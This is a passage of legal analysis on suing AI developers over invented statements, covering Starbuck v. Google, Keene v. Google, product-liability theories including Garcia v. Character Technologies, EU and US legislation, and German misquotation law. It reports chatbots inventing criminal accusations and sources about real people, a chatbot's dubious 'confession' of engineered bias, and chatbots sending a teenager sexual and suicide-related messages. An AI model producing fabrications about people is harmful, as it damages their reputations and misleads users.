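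### What Robby Starbuck told Google

*Starbuck* is the first case to show how these arguments fare against a developer that had received complaints. Starbuck wants $15 million from Google. Volokh's posts, collected as Reason's *Large Libel Models*, list at least nine AI libel claims in US courts, including this one. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its AI. According to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on bias.

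Starbuck says he began notifying Google well before the statements he is suing over. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained on X again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee emailed to say that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 Starbuck sent written complaints that reached Google's legal department.

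Starbuck lists 22 outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Five appeared two days after the second legal notice and fifteen within nine days of it. The allegations in the outputs include sexual assault, rape of a minor, stalking, a criminal conviction and, in the last output, shooting a man in the leg. The claim that he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol appears four times. Starbuck says all of it is invented, including sources that Google's tools cited, and Google did not argue in its motion that any of it was true.

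Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the complaint didn't show actual malice. On 24 July 2026 Adams denied the motion in full. The notices were central to the decision. Adams found it possible that they identified the same accusations, that they reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted and did nothing. Google objected that the notices had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to write to the engineers, and would not assume that the legal department played no part in policing the output.

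Adams also gave some weight to the older posts about Bard, because the merger meant that the two products might share a defect. The allegedly invented sources got some weight too, based on *Biro v. Condé Nast* (2013), where a federal judge listed fabrication among the kinds of circumstantial evidence that can show actual malice. That list comes from cases about human writers, such as the one in *Carson*. Applying it to a model assumes the awareness that the claimant has to prove, and Google will have good reason to argue this later in the case.

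Google also argued that its warnings to users showed an absence of malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings without evidence and added that Google had cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood, which is what Starbuck alleges.

### How little the ruling settles

In Delaware, a complaint survives a motion to dismiss if the claimant could conceivably succeed. Federal courts set a higher bar, a plausible claim. Delaware's rules also let a claimant allege malice in general terms. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which introduces a discussion with Volokh, calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Another court could dismiss the same complaint. The claimant needs clear and convincing proof only after the parties have exchanged evidence.

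The parties agreed for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure. Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so that question remains open. The court has not yet been shown what the legal notices said. If they complained only of "repeated defamation" without naming an accusation, they would prove much less than Adams was willing to suppose. Starbuck must also name the people at Google responsible for a Gemini answer before he can win, and it is not yet settled who they are.

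Adams also did not find that Google could have stopped the outputs. Google objected that Starbuck had never explained how it could have done so, and Adams replied only that a complaint need not include that explanation. Whether Google could have stopped the outputs may be the hardest point in the case at trial.

### A chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is output from Google's AI. He says its answers to questions included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and a count of 2,843,917 different users to whom it had given false statements about him.

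If engineers had built a model to smear Starbuck, the lack of a human author would not be a problem for his case, because somebody would have intended the falsehoods even without choosing the words. Political hostility by itself is not actual malice, but under *Harte-Hanks* a jury may consider motive along with other evidence. The theory is legally sound, but its success depends on whether the chatbot's answers prove that engineers built the model for that purpose.

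Google pointed out that Starbuck's whole case is that its AI makes false statements about him, yet he wants the court to believe the AI on this one point. Adams declined to infer that the AI's admissions were false, because a court can't draw that inference in Google's favour on a motion to dismiss. It was possible, on this record, that the AI could examine its own design and had reported it accurately. Adams called the theory sensational and left it for the parties to investigate. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), a commentary by the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert, is about this theory.

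Volokh had already called the chatbot's supposed admissions red herrings when Starbuck filed the suit. He does not think a defendant's AI can admit anything on its behalf, or that its answers are even evidence of the facts. His argument is the stronger one. An admission counts against a company because a person with authority or knowledge made it, and a chatbot has neither. Unless Google connected the chatbot to usage records, the chatbot could not have counted the people who had read about Starbuck. The exactness of its figure, 2,843,917, is not evidence of accuracy, since chatbots also gave Kalai's team exact but wrong dissertation titles. The question may also have suggested the answer. Google says the suit rests on "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations".

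Anyone can test such an admission by asking the chatbot the same question in fresh conversations, without accusing the company of anything, and checking whether the number and the motive stay the same. If they change each time, the chatbot made them up. If they don't, the chatbot might be repeating news reports of the lawsuit, so the claimant would still need Google's records. Training instructions, the guidelines given to people who rate answers, and internal messages about Starbuck would be real evidence of designed bias.

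### Publishing again after notice

Volokh gives far more weight to the complaints Starbuck sent. He writes that if Google's executives and lawyers knew its AI was producing these falsehoods and the company kept publishing them, that might be enough for actual malice. He applied the same test when Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* quoted Volokh as saying that Walters could not claim knowing falsehood because he did not appear to have told the company about the problem and asked it to stop.

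Notice that a statement is false is better evidence of actual malice against an AI developer than against a newspaper. L. B. Sullivan demanded a retraction from the *Times* and did not get one, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice. The advertisement had already appeared, and what the *Times* learned afterwards could not change what its staff had believed when it ran. An AI service composes a new answer for each user. If it repeats the Ruiz quotation a month after the mayor's letter, that is a new publication, made when the developer's staff already had the letter.

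Developers can reasonably reply that politicians often deny true stories, and *Harte-Hanks* accepts that the press need not believe a denial, however vehement. If developers had to suppress an answer whenever an official complained, officials could remove accurate reporting about themselves by threatening to sue, which is the harm *Sullivan* was meant to prevent.

A denial carries more weight when it concerns a fabricated quotation, because the developer can check it. A software company may be unable to determine whether a mayor took a bribe, but it can usually search a named newspaper's archive to see whether the paper printed an interview. A developer that searched, found nothing and kept showing the quotation would struggle to argue that it had no serious doubts.

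### *Keene v. Google*

James Keene's suit tests the notice theory in federal court, where the pleading standard is harder to meet. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed and treated Keene as a limited-purpose public figure, who must prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, which Bot Mutiny describes in detail. Google had not responded to it as of 15 October.

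Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. The first complaints concerned Google's claim, falsely attributed to Wikipedia, that he was serving a life sentence. He says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. The AI probably confused him with Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence. Keene is famous for befriending Hall in prison on the FBI's behalf.

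He alleges that the service returned to the subject in 2026:

- On 15 June it said that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina.
- On 8 July it called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On 27 September it called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin".
- On 28 September it said that he had received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

The June statement is by far the most useful to Keene. It repeats the accusation he had reported more than a year earlier, and Google's alleged apology makes it hard to argue that the company disbelieved him. The later statements help him less. Keene did go to prison over drugs, so Google can argue that "kingpin" exaggerates something true. He denies ever selling guns or facing a weapons charge, but no one at Google would have learned that from a letter saying he isn't a murderer.

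Keene treats the whole seventeen months as one failure to correct misinformation, and says this shows actual malice or reckless disregard. A court will probably examine each statement separately. An apology and a failed repair might even help Google if its staff believed the problem was fixed. Keene needs to show that someone knew it wasn't. The complaint also gives inconsistent damages figures, with at least $2.5 million on its first page and what looks like $250 million later.

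### How exact must a notice be?

Unlike a newspaper, which usually repeats a libel word for word, a model may phrase the same accusation differently every time, so a rule that required notice of the exact sentence would barely help claimants. After a formal legal warning, Google's AI in Germany gave an answer "similar in substance" to its earlier ones, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

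A vague notice, such as a complaint that the service "keeps lying about me," gives the provider almost no information about whether the next answer will be false. The provider's knowledge is then close to the general knowledge of error that was not enough to prove actual malice in *Walters*.

The material change test from *Masson* suggests a workable rule between these, though no court has adopted it for this purpose. If a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone does not make a quotation false, it should not make a known falsehood unknown either. Suppose Mayor Ruiz's notice sets out the sentence, states that the mayor never gave the local paper an interview about the hospital or said anything of the kind to anyone, and encloses the editor's letter. The developer later shows one of these answers:

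| Later answer | Would the notice cover it? |
|---|---|
| The same sentence, credited to the same paper | Yes |
| "We were aware of the errors and kept quiet", credited to the same paper | Yes, since the meaning is the same and the editor has confirmed that there was no interview |
| The same confession, credited to a television station | Probably, because the mayor denied saying it to anyone, but the editor's letter proves nothing about the station |
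| "I took money from the company that supplied the pumps" | No, because it is a new accusation |

The developer can object that nobody doubted the new sentence in the second and third rows because nobody saw it. But someone decided to leave the service running after learning that it was presenting a false confession by the mayor. That person's doubt concerned the accusation, which is what injures the mayor.

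A good-faith repair should make a large difference to whether a developer is found to have acted with actual malice. It is easy to block one sentence but much harder to block an idea in every possible wording, and a filter that refused every question about the mayor and the hospital would also block accurate reporting about a public official. A developer that installed a sensible filter and missed a variant has probably been careless at worst, a defence that isn't available to one that received the editor's letter and did nothing.

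The same reasoning applies to model updates. A notice about last year's model is weak evidence if the developer has replaced the system that produced the error, but better evidence if the new product still uses the same search index or has produced the same confession. Starbuck's posts about Bard are open to the objection that the system has since been replaced, which his 2025 legal notices largely avoid.

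### What Mayor Ruiz can prove

The mayor would very likely lose on the original facts, which involve one answer to one user and no earlier complaint. The developer's general knowledge that its model makes errors is not enough, and nothing suggests that the developer designed the model to harm a small-town mayor or avoided evidence about this interview. The table of unmatched quotations might give the mayor an argument, but only if the developer kept such records and a manager had read them.

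The mayor's lawyer should therefore send a notice before doing almost anything else. It should go to the developer's legal department and to its channel for reporting errors, because the lawyer will later need to identify a responsible person who read it. The notice should include the answer, the question that produced it, the date and the editor's letter. With these, the developer can check the facts in a few minutes.

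Next, the mayor needs to show that a later answer reached somebody else. The mayor's staff can ask the question again to see whether the error persists, but the answers they get may not support a claim. Volokh distinguishes people whom a falsehood might have deceived from people who already knew about it and were investigating, like Riehl in *Walters*. The best evidence would come from an ordinary resident who asked about the hospital after the notice and believed the reply. Without such a resident, the lawyer would have to look for one in the developer's logs.

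The lawyer should also request the developer's internal records of how it handled the complaint. A ticket marked "confirmed false, no action" would be nearly as strong evidence of actual malice as a reporter's admission that he knew a quotation was false. If the records instead show that an engineer added a filter and tested it, the claim would probably fail.

Even if this theory succeeded, the mayor could recover only for harm done after the notice. If a reporter had already copied the first answer into a story, the developer would owe nothing for most of the damage.

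## Suing over the model as a defective product

Mayor Ruiz's libel claim probably fails because nobody at the developer knew or doubted anything about the quotation. Product liability, the law on injuries caused by defective goods, depends instead on whether the goods were defective. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle can recover without showing what anyone at the bottling plant knew or how carefully they worked. If an AI search service is a product and an invented quotation is a defect in it, the mayor would seem to be able to recover without proving actual malice.

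The modern American rule comes largely from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a home power tool threw a piece of wood that hit its user on the forehead. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective goods because the injured people cannot protect themselves. Most states followed. The claimant need not have bought or used the product. The Florida Supreme Court extended the rule to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), which matters here because Ruiz never used the AI service.

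### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Liability is fully strict, so the manufacturer pays even if its quality control was excellent. Ruiz's lawyer could argue that the developer designed a service that reports real interviews, and that this answer departed from that design. The developer would reply that the model worked as built, because it always writes by choosing likely words, and likely words are sometimes false. If each answer counted as a separate unit, the developer would owe damages for every harmful false sentence, whatever care it took. The Georgia judge in *Walters* rejected liability of that kind.

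A design defect is present in every unit. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. The quotation check from the negligence claim is a good candidate for Ruiz. The service could put words in quotation marks only if they pass the check, and otherwise tell the user that it found no interview. The comparison of costs and benefits is close to Judge Hand's formula, so the lawyer can reuse the same figures.

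Courts judge a design as of the time the product left the maker's control. Unlike a car, an AI service runs on the developer's computers and changes every few weeks, so a court could reasonably treat each update as a new release. A developer would then struggle to argue that quotation checks were unknown when it designed the product.

California law favors claimants more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would reduce what Ruiz has to spend on experts. But in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make a newspaper prove the truth of its stories on matters of public concern, because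 that burden would deter true speech. A developer would argue that having to prove its design was reasonable would also deter true speech.

Ruiz's remaining theory is failure to warn. The developer already tells users that answers may contain mistakes, so Ruiz would have to argue that this warning was too general and that a careful company would have put "not checked against the source" beside the quotation. Ruiz would also have to show that the user would have noticed the specific warning and discounted the confession.

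American law sometimes also requires sellers to warn people after the sale, if they learn of a serious danger and can identify those at risk. An AI developer often can, because it logs who received which answer. Once Ruiz had complained, the developer could message those users to say that the interview never happened, much as carmakers notify owners of a recall. No court appears to have required an AI developer to do this over a libel, but it would help Ruiz more than any warning on the original page.

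### A tool without intentions

Scholars proposed this approach soon after the first chatbot libel complaints. The Washington Times (2023) found them divided between defamation and product liability, with Catherine Sharkey of New York University asking how publication works when a person is interacting with a machine. Product liability does not require publication. *Bots Behaving Badly*, by the law professor Nina Brown, argues for a product liability approach to defamation by chatbots. Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* takes up the prior question of when an AI company owes anyone a duty of care over what its system writes.

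Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the most general argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They observe that much of the law makes liability depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so these rules might immunise anyone who acts through one. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Responsibility would then fall on the people who design, deploy and use the program.

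An objective test fits the pharmacist's case because negligence is already an objective standard. In the mayor's case it conflicts with the Constitution, because *St. Amant* rejected an objective test for claims by public officials. A state court cannot revive that test just because the defendant used a machine. The Supreme Court could, but it designed actual malice to be hard to prove and may not see the mayor's difficulty as a flaw.

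*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It relies on experiments in which autonomous agents kept to goals and formed strategies. If a court treated the model's invention as a knowing falsehood, the developer might be liable, as the Cleveland newspaper was for its reporter's lie in *Cantrell*. That treatment might be justified if an agent had set out to discredit Ruiz, but the theory fits this case poorly because a search service that filled in a typical quotation for a hospital story had no aim concerning Ruiz.

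Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley are more cautious about what any of these routes can achieve. Their article *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) applies the law on defamation, wrongful death and speech that forms part of a crime to the kinds of output that safety testers provoke from models. They find many obstacles to liability but oppose blanket immunity, and conclude that the result depends closely on how the system works. Under Ruiz's proposed alternative design, for example, a service that displays only words it has found in a source would invent fewer quotations. It would also have a better Section 230 defence for any false ones it displayed, because somebody else would have written them.

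### Mushrooms, charts and chatbots

A developer's first defense to a product claim will be that words are not a product. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. The federal appeals court in California held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, reasoning that strict liability would make people afraid to share what they know.

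The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which are also printed information but which other judges had treated as products. It called the charts highly technical tools, comparable to a compass, and said the guide was like a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. Claimants against AI developers now quote that remark, but an AI search answer resembles both a chart and a book. Software produces it mechanically for a user who wants a quick result, as with a chart, but the user receives prose about the world, as with a book.

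Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced a similar mixture in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app, most of which imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought product liability and other claims. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

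Garcia complained about what the chatbots wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no means of reporting problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but she relied on cases about apps. In one, a Florida court had treated Lyft's driver app as a product because the alleged defect was that it distracted drivers. She held that Character A.I. was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

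Ruiz's lawyer should therefore describe the defect without mentioning the sentence's meaning. "The service puts quotation marks around text it has not matched to any source" is true whether the quotation is bland or damaging. The developer would answer that Ruiz's injury still comes entirely from the meaning of the words, and that every libel is possible only because of some flaw in how the publisher worked, yet a newspaper without fact-checkers is not a defective product. The developer's argument seems stronger, because an age check would have kept Setzer out of the conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, while Ruiz's proposed check works by testing the words themselves. But the distinction is narrow, and another judge might find that *Garcia* covers both.

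The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* makes the ruling sound broader than it was. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Eric Goldman's blog had already warned that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope about the outcome. Libel claimants have even less precedent to rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) expected them to plead false output as a design defect, but noted that most suits over AI falsehoods had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often without a substantive ruling.

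### Reputation as an injury

In American product liability law, the *Restatement* covers physical harm to people and their property, and most states refuse product claims for financial loss alone, leaving those to contract law. Ruiz has no contract with the developer. Ruiz also has no harm that a traditional product claim would compensate, however badly the developer designed the service, unless Ruiz can show a physical injury, or an illness in a state that accepts one without physical impact.

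Ruiz could reply that courts set this limit for defective machines, where the usual financial complaint is that the machine didn't work. A machine that writes about people will most often injure them by changing what others believe about them, so a rule that ignores reputation would exclude the most predictable harm. That is a sensible argument for changing the rule, and courts have extended product liability before. But judges usually do so when the injured person would otherwise have no remedy. Defamation law already covers damage to reputation, so a judge is likely to tell Ruiz to sue for defamation instead.

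### Renaming the claim

The constitutional objection is probably the strongest, because no state court or legislature can remove it. *Sullivan* would offer little protection if claimants could avoid it by relabeling a defamation claim as a product defect claim. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar workaround in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had published a crude parody advertisement about the evangelist Jerry Falwell, who lost his libel claim but won damages for emotional distress. The Court reversed the award, holding that public figures cannot recover for emotional distress over a publication like this one without showing a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

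The federal appeals court in Richmond applied the same reasoning to business losses in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Two ABC reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, then secretly filmed how it handled meat. Food Lion sued over the deception and trespass rather than for libel, and sought damages for sales and goodwill lost because of the broadcast. The court reversed the fraud verdict but upheld liability for trespass and for the reporters' disloyalty to their employer. It refused damages for lost sales and goodwill because Food Lion could recover them only by meeting the libel standard.

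*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) is the best precedent for a claimant. Two newspapers promised Dan Cohen, a campaign worker, not to name him as a source, then named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court let him sue on the broken promise because the law on promises applies to everyone and affects the press only incidentally. Ruiz can argue that product law is equally general. But the Court also noted that Cohen wanted compensation for losing his job, not for injury to his reputation, and what the papers printed about him was true. If the hospital suspends Ruiz, it will be because it believes a false sentence, so the lost wages would result from injury to Ruiz's reputation.

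Ruiz could try to avoid all this by arguing that a model's output isn't speech. In *Garcia*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was that early in the case, because the company hadn't explained why a language model's words are expressive. She drew on a doubt Justice Barrett raised in 2024 about whether a platform that leaves its moderation to a language model has made any human choice about what to express. Yet Conway also let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, and *Sullivan* was as much about what the public may hear as about what newspapers may print. Ruiz would also have to argue, awkwardly, that the sentence communicated a confession well enough to ruin a career but was not communication for constitutional purposes. A lawyer can plead inconsistent theories, but a judge may notice the inconsistency.

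If the fault rules do apply, they rule out the manufacturing theory on a public matter such as hospital safety, because *Gertz* forbids liability without fault. The pharmacist's design claim can survive if it depends on a reasonable alternative design, because proving such a claim comes very close to proving negligence. The mayor would also have to show actual malice, as in the libel claim.

### Europe's directive

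Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly defines software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory preamble) confirm that this includes AI systems. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases where it refuses. Each of these features would help Ruiz.

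But a false quotation falls outside the directive in almost every case, because the list of recoverable damage doesn't include harm to reputation. The list covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers property damage and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. The recitals exclude financial loss and invasion of privacy on their own. If the quotation had caused Ruiz to develop diagnosed depression, the illness itself would be recoverable damage.

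Even then, the developer could cite another recital, under which information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive leaves other national claims intact, so a European plaintiff like Ruiz could still sue for libel.

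### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would go much further for someone like Ruiz. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they "exercised all possible care". A claimant would not need a contract with the developer. The bill's definition of a design includes the system's unexpected behaviours, which would answer the argument that nobody designed the model to invent interviews. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, while many states allow one year for libel.

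Its definition of harm is the most important difference from existing law:

| Injury | Traditional US product law | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm alone | Seldom | If medically recognised | Yes |
| Financial loss alone | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | No | No | Yes |

A false quotation therefore seems to fall inside the bill. But one of the bill's findings describes it as setting product liability guidelines "without implicating expressive speech". A developer would argue that Congress meant other reputational injuries, such as when an AI system wrongly flags a customer to a bank as a fraudster. It would be strange to read "reputational injury" as excluding the most common way of injuring a reputation, but a court might do so to avoid a constitutional problem. Even if a court applied the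 bill to the Ruiz quotation, *Gertz* would still prevent strict liability, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment by statute.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Ruiz is a third party and nobody intended the quotation, so liability would depend on whether writing a sentence about someone counts as an action against them. The words can be read that way, but the sponsors appear to have had other harms in mind. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,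 discusses models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and threats to public safety and critical infrastructure, but not harm to reputation. A court would probably want clearer language before applying a law about dangerous AI agents to libel. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

Three other proposals would change parts of the picture:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It is aimed at harm done by AI agents, so a search answer is again an awkward fit.
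- The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for states that would designate the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Since claims would still go through each state's product liability law, settling that a model is a product wouldn't by itself make reputation a recoverable loss.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would repeal Section 230 two years after it became law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Ruiz could then stop arguing about whether another provider supplied the words, but would still have to prove fault.

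### What the design claim adds to negligence

For the pharmacist, the design claim is mainly useful today for proving negligence within the libel suit. Walters lost partly because he attacked the whole decision to release ChatGPT, and the alternative-design test requires a more specific claim. The lawyer must name the missing feature and show that it was practical and would have stopped this quotation. Jurors then only have to compare the service with and without a quotation check, which is simpler than deciding whether a developer resembles a newspaper or a software company.

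A separate product claim could also matter if the search service licensed its model from another firm. In a libel suit, that firm would argue that it only supplied a component and published nothing about Ruiz. Product law makes a component's supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that work made the product defective. Ruiz would still have to overcome the objections about words and reputation, but the licence and the messages between the two companies' engineers might show who decided to leave out the check.

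The mayor gains much less from a design claim. The mayor will still have to prove actual malice, and a judge may dismiss the claim before the developer has to hand over any documents. If the claim survives that long, the lawyer can ask for the developer's test results and its reasons for rejecting safer designs. Those records might show what a manager knew, which is the evidence missing from the mayor's libel claim.

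Either version of Ruiz should file the product claim with the libel claim, before the libel deadline. Courts often apply that deadline to any claim that is really about a damaging falsehood, so a pharmacist who relied on the longer deadline for defective-product claims could lose both claims.

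## Claims in Germany and the European Union

A German court can order someone to stop repeating a false statement even if no one was at fault, but fault matters if the claimant also wants money. In the United States, a public official who cannot prove actual malice usually gets neither the order nor the money. If Dana Ruiz lived and worked in Munich and the same AI answer appeared there, the mayor could seek the order on the same terms as the pharmacist, and neither would have to show what anyone at the developer knew.

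The order to stop rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property and which the courts extend by analogy to a person's reputation. The claim for money usually rests on section 823, which requires intent or negligence. The European Union has no common libel law, so the rules differ in France, Spain and Poland. But in every member state, EU law provides an exemption for companies that store other people's content and requires personal data to be kept accurate.

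### A right to one's own words

Section 823 protects life, body, health, freedom, property and any "other right". Reputation isn't on the list, and for half a century German courts declined to add it. West Germany's postwar constitution protects human dignity and the free development of personality, and in the 1950s the courts began to treat a general right of personality as one of the "other rights". *The German Approach to Damages* (1999) describes remedies that the courts attached to this right, including the right to publish a counter-statement.

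This right protects a person's reputation and their control over how their views reach the public, so a false quotation can infringe it even if the words are not insulting.

An early case concerned Princess Soraya, the divorced wife of the Shah of Iran, who was living in Germany. In April 1961 an illustrated weekly ran a front-page interview with her about her private life. A freelance journalist had invented all of it, and the publisher had not checked whether the interview took place. She won DM 15,000. The publisher filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the Civil Code allowed money for injured feelings only where a statute expressly provided for it, and that judges had therefore made up the remedy. The Federal Constitutional Court (1973) upheld the award, reasoning that judges may go beyond the text of a statute to give effect to constitutional values.

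The publisher was in a position similar to an AI developer's, because it had not checked words that someone else composed. In an American court, a failure to investigate would not have been enough to establish fault toward a claimant as famous as Soraya. The comparison is limited because the weekly chose to put her private life on its cover to sell copies, while nobody at the developer chose Ruiz as a subject. The civil courts gave weight to the weekly's motive.

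The leading case on misquotation began in November 1974, after terrorists murdered the president of the Berlin Court of Appeal. A television commentator, whom the University of Freiburg names as Matthias Walden, accused intellectuals of preparing the ground for violence. He said the novelist Heinrich Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of pursuing the terrorists "in a merciless hunt". Böll sued for DM 100,000.

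An appeal court awarded DM 40,000, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reversed. It accepted that the "dungheap" remark was untrue but thought the remark added little. It treated the other two quotations as accurate because an average reader could defensibly have understood Böll's ambiguous texts that way.

The Federal Constitutional Court set that judgment aside in its *Böll* decision (1980). It held that freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, because wrong information does not help people form opinions and quoting correctly is not hard. A critic may give a personal reading of an ambiguous remark, but must make clear that it is a reading. The court also explained that a quotation does special damage because it has the force of a fact and the person quoted is "brought to testify against himself". This reasoning fits the sentence attributed to Ruiz very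 well.

### *Böll* and the material change test

The approach that the German judges rejected in 1980 resembles the "rational interpretation" test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Masson* eleven years later. But American law protects speakers only against a damaging change of meaning, while German law protects them against being misrepresented and makes the person quoting bear the risk of ambiguity.

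| What Ruiz said | What the AI answer puts in quotation marks | Material change test | *Böll* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We were aware of the dosing problem for weeks and didn't report it" | "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing" | No claim, because the meaning is the same | Probably no claim, because the answer does not misrepresent Ruiz's position |
| "Everyone could see something was off with the doses" | "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing" | A jury could find a material change | Unlawful unless the answer marks the words as an interpretation |
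| Nothing | "Every dose that leaves our pharmacy is checked twice" | False but harmless, so no libel | An order to stop is possible |
| Nothing | "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing" | False and damaging | Unlawful |

The third row shows the largest and least certain difference. The *Böll* judges described a right against invented statements that harm a person's social standing as that person defines it. A pharmacist who had publicly refused to vouch for the hospital's procedures could say that the bland sentence does this, but one who agrees with the sentence would have a much weaker complaint.

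The German rule looks better suited to AI because a developer can easily have the service drop the quotation marks and write "Ruiz suggested that". *Böll* gives the developer a reason to do this, whereas the material change test lets it keep the quotation marks and hope the meaning survived.

In *Böll*, the Constitutional Court sent the case back for the civil courts to consider whether the interference or the fault was grave enough to justify damages. Böll received his DM 40,000 in 1981.

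### What a false quotation costs

Ruiz could recover lost pay by proving ordinary negligence under section 824 of the Civil Code, which closely fits the facts. It covers a false statement of fact that endangers someone's livelihood, and it applies to a defendant who did not know the statement was false but should have.

Money for injured dignity is harder to get, because courts award it only when the infringement is grave and no other remedy is adequate. They consider how severe the intrusion was, what prompted the publication, what the motive was and how much the publisher was to blame.

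The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 1994) applied these conditions to an invented interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco about her private life and state of mind. The magazine publisher knew that she refused interviews. Its magazines also ran false stories about her plans to remarry. The court required no proof of fault for a retraction. The publisher had to print it on the front page, in a type size the court prescribed, so that it would reach people who only glance at magazines on a news-stand. The type could be smaller than the original headline, because press freedom entitled the publisher to keep room for other stories.

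The court found that two of the publications were deliberate and the third was at least negligent. It held that the monetary award must be a "real deterrent" where a publisher exploits someone's personality for profit, and that the lower court should have considered the profit the publisher hoped to make. After the case returned to the lower court, the award rose from DM 30,000 to DM 180,000.

The Caroline case does not support an argument by Ruiz that an AI developer also profits from invented quotations, at least before anyone complains. The publisher made money from a specific lie about Caroline, while a developer earns about the same whether or not an answer mentions Ruiz. Ruiz would have a stronger argument if the developer refused a correction, because the court counted it against the publisher that Caroline had to sue through three levels of courts to get one.

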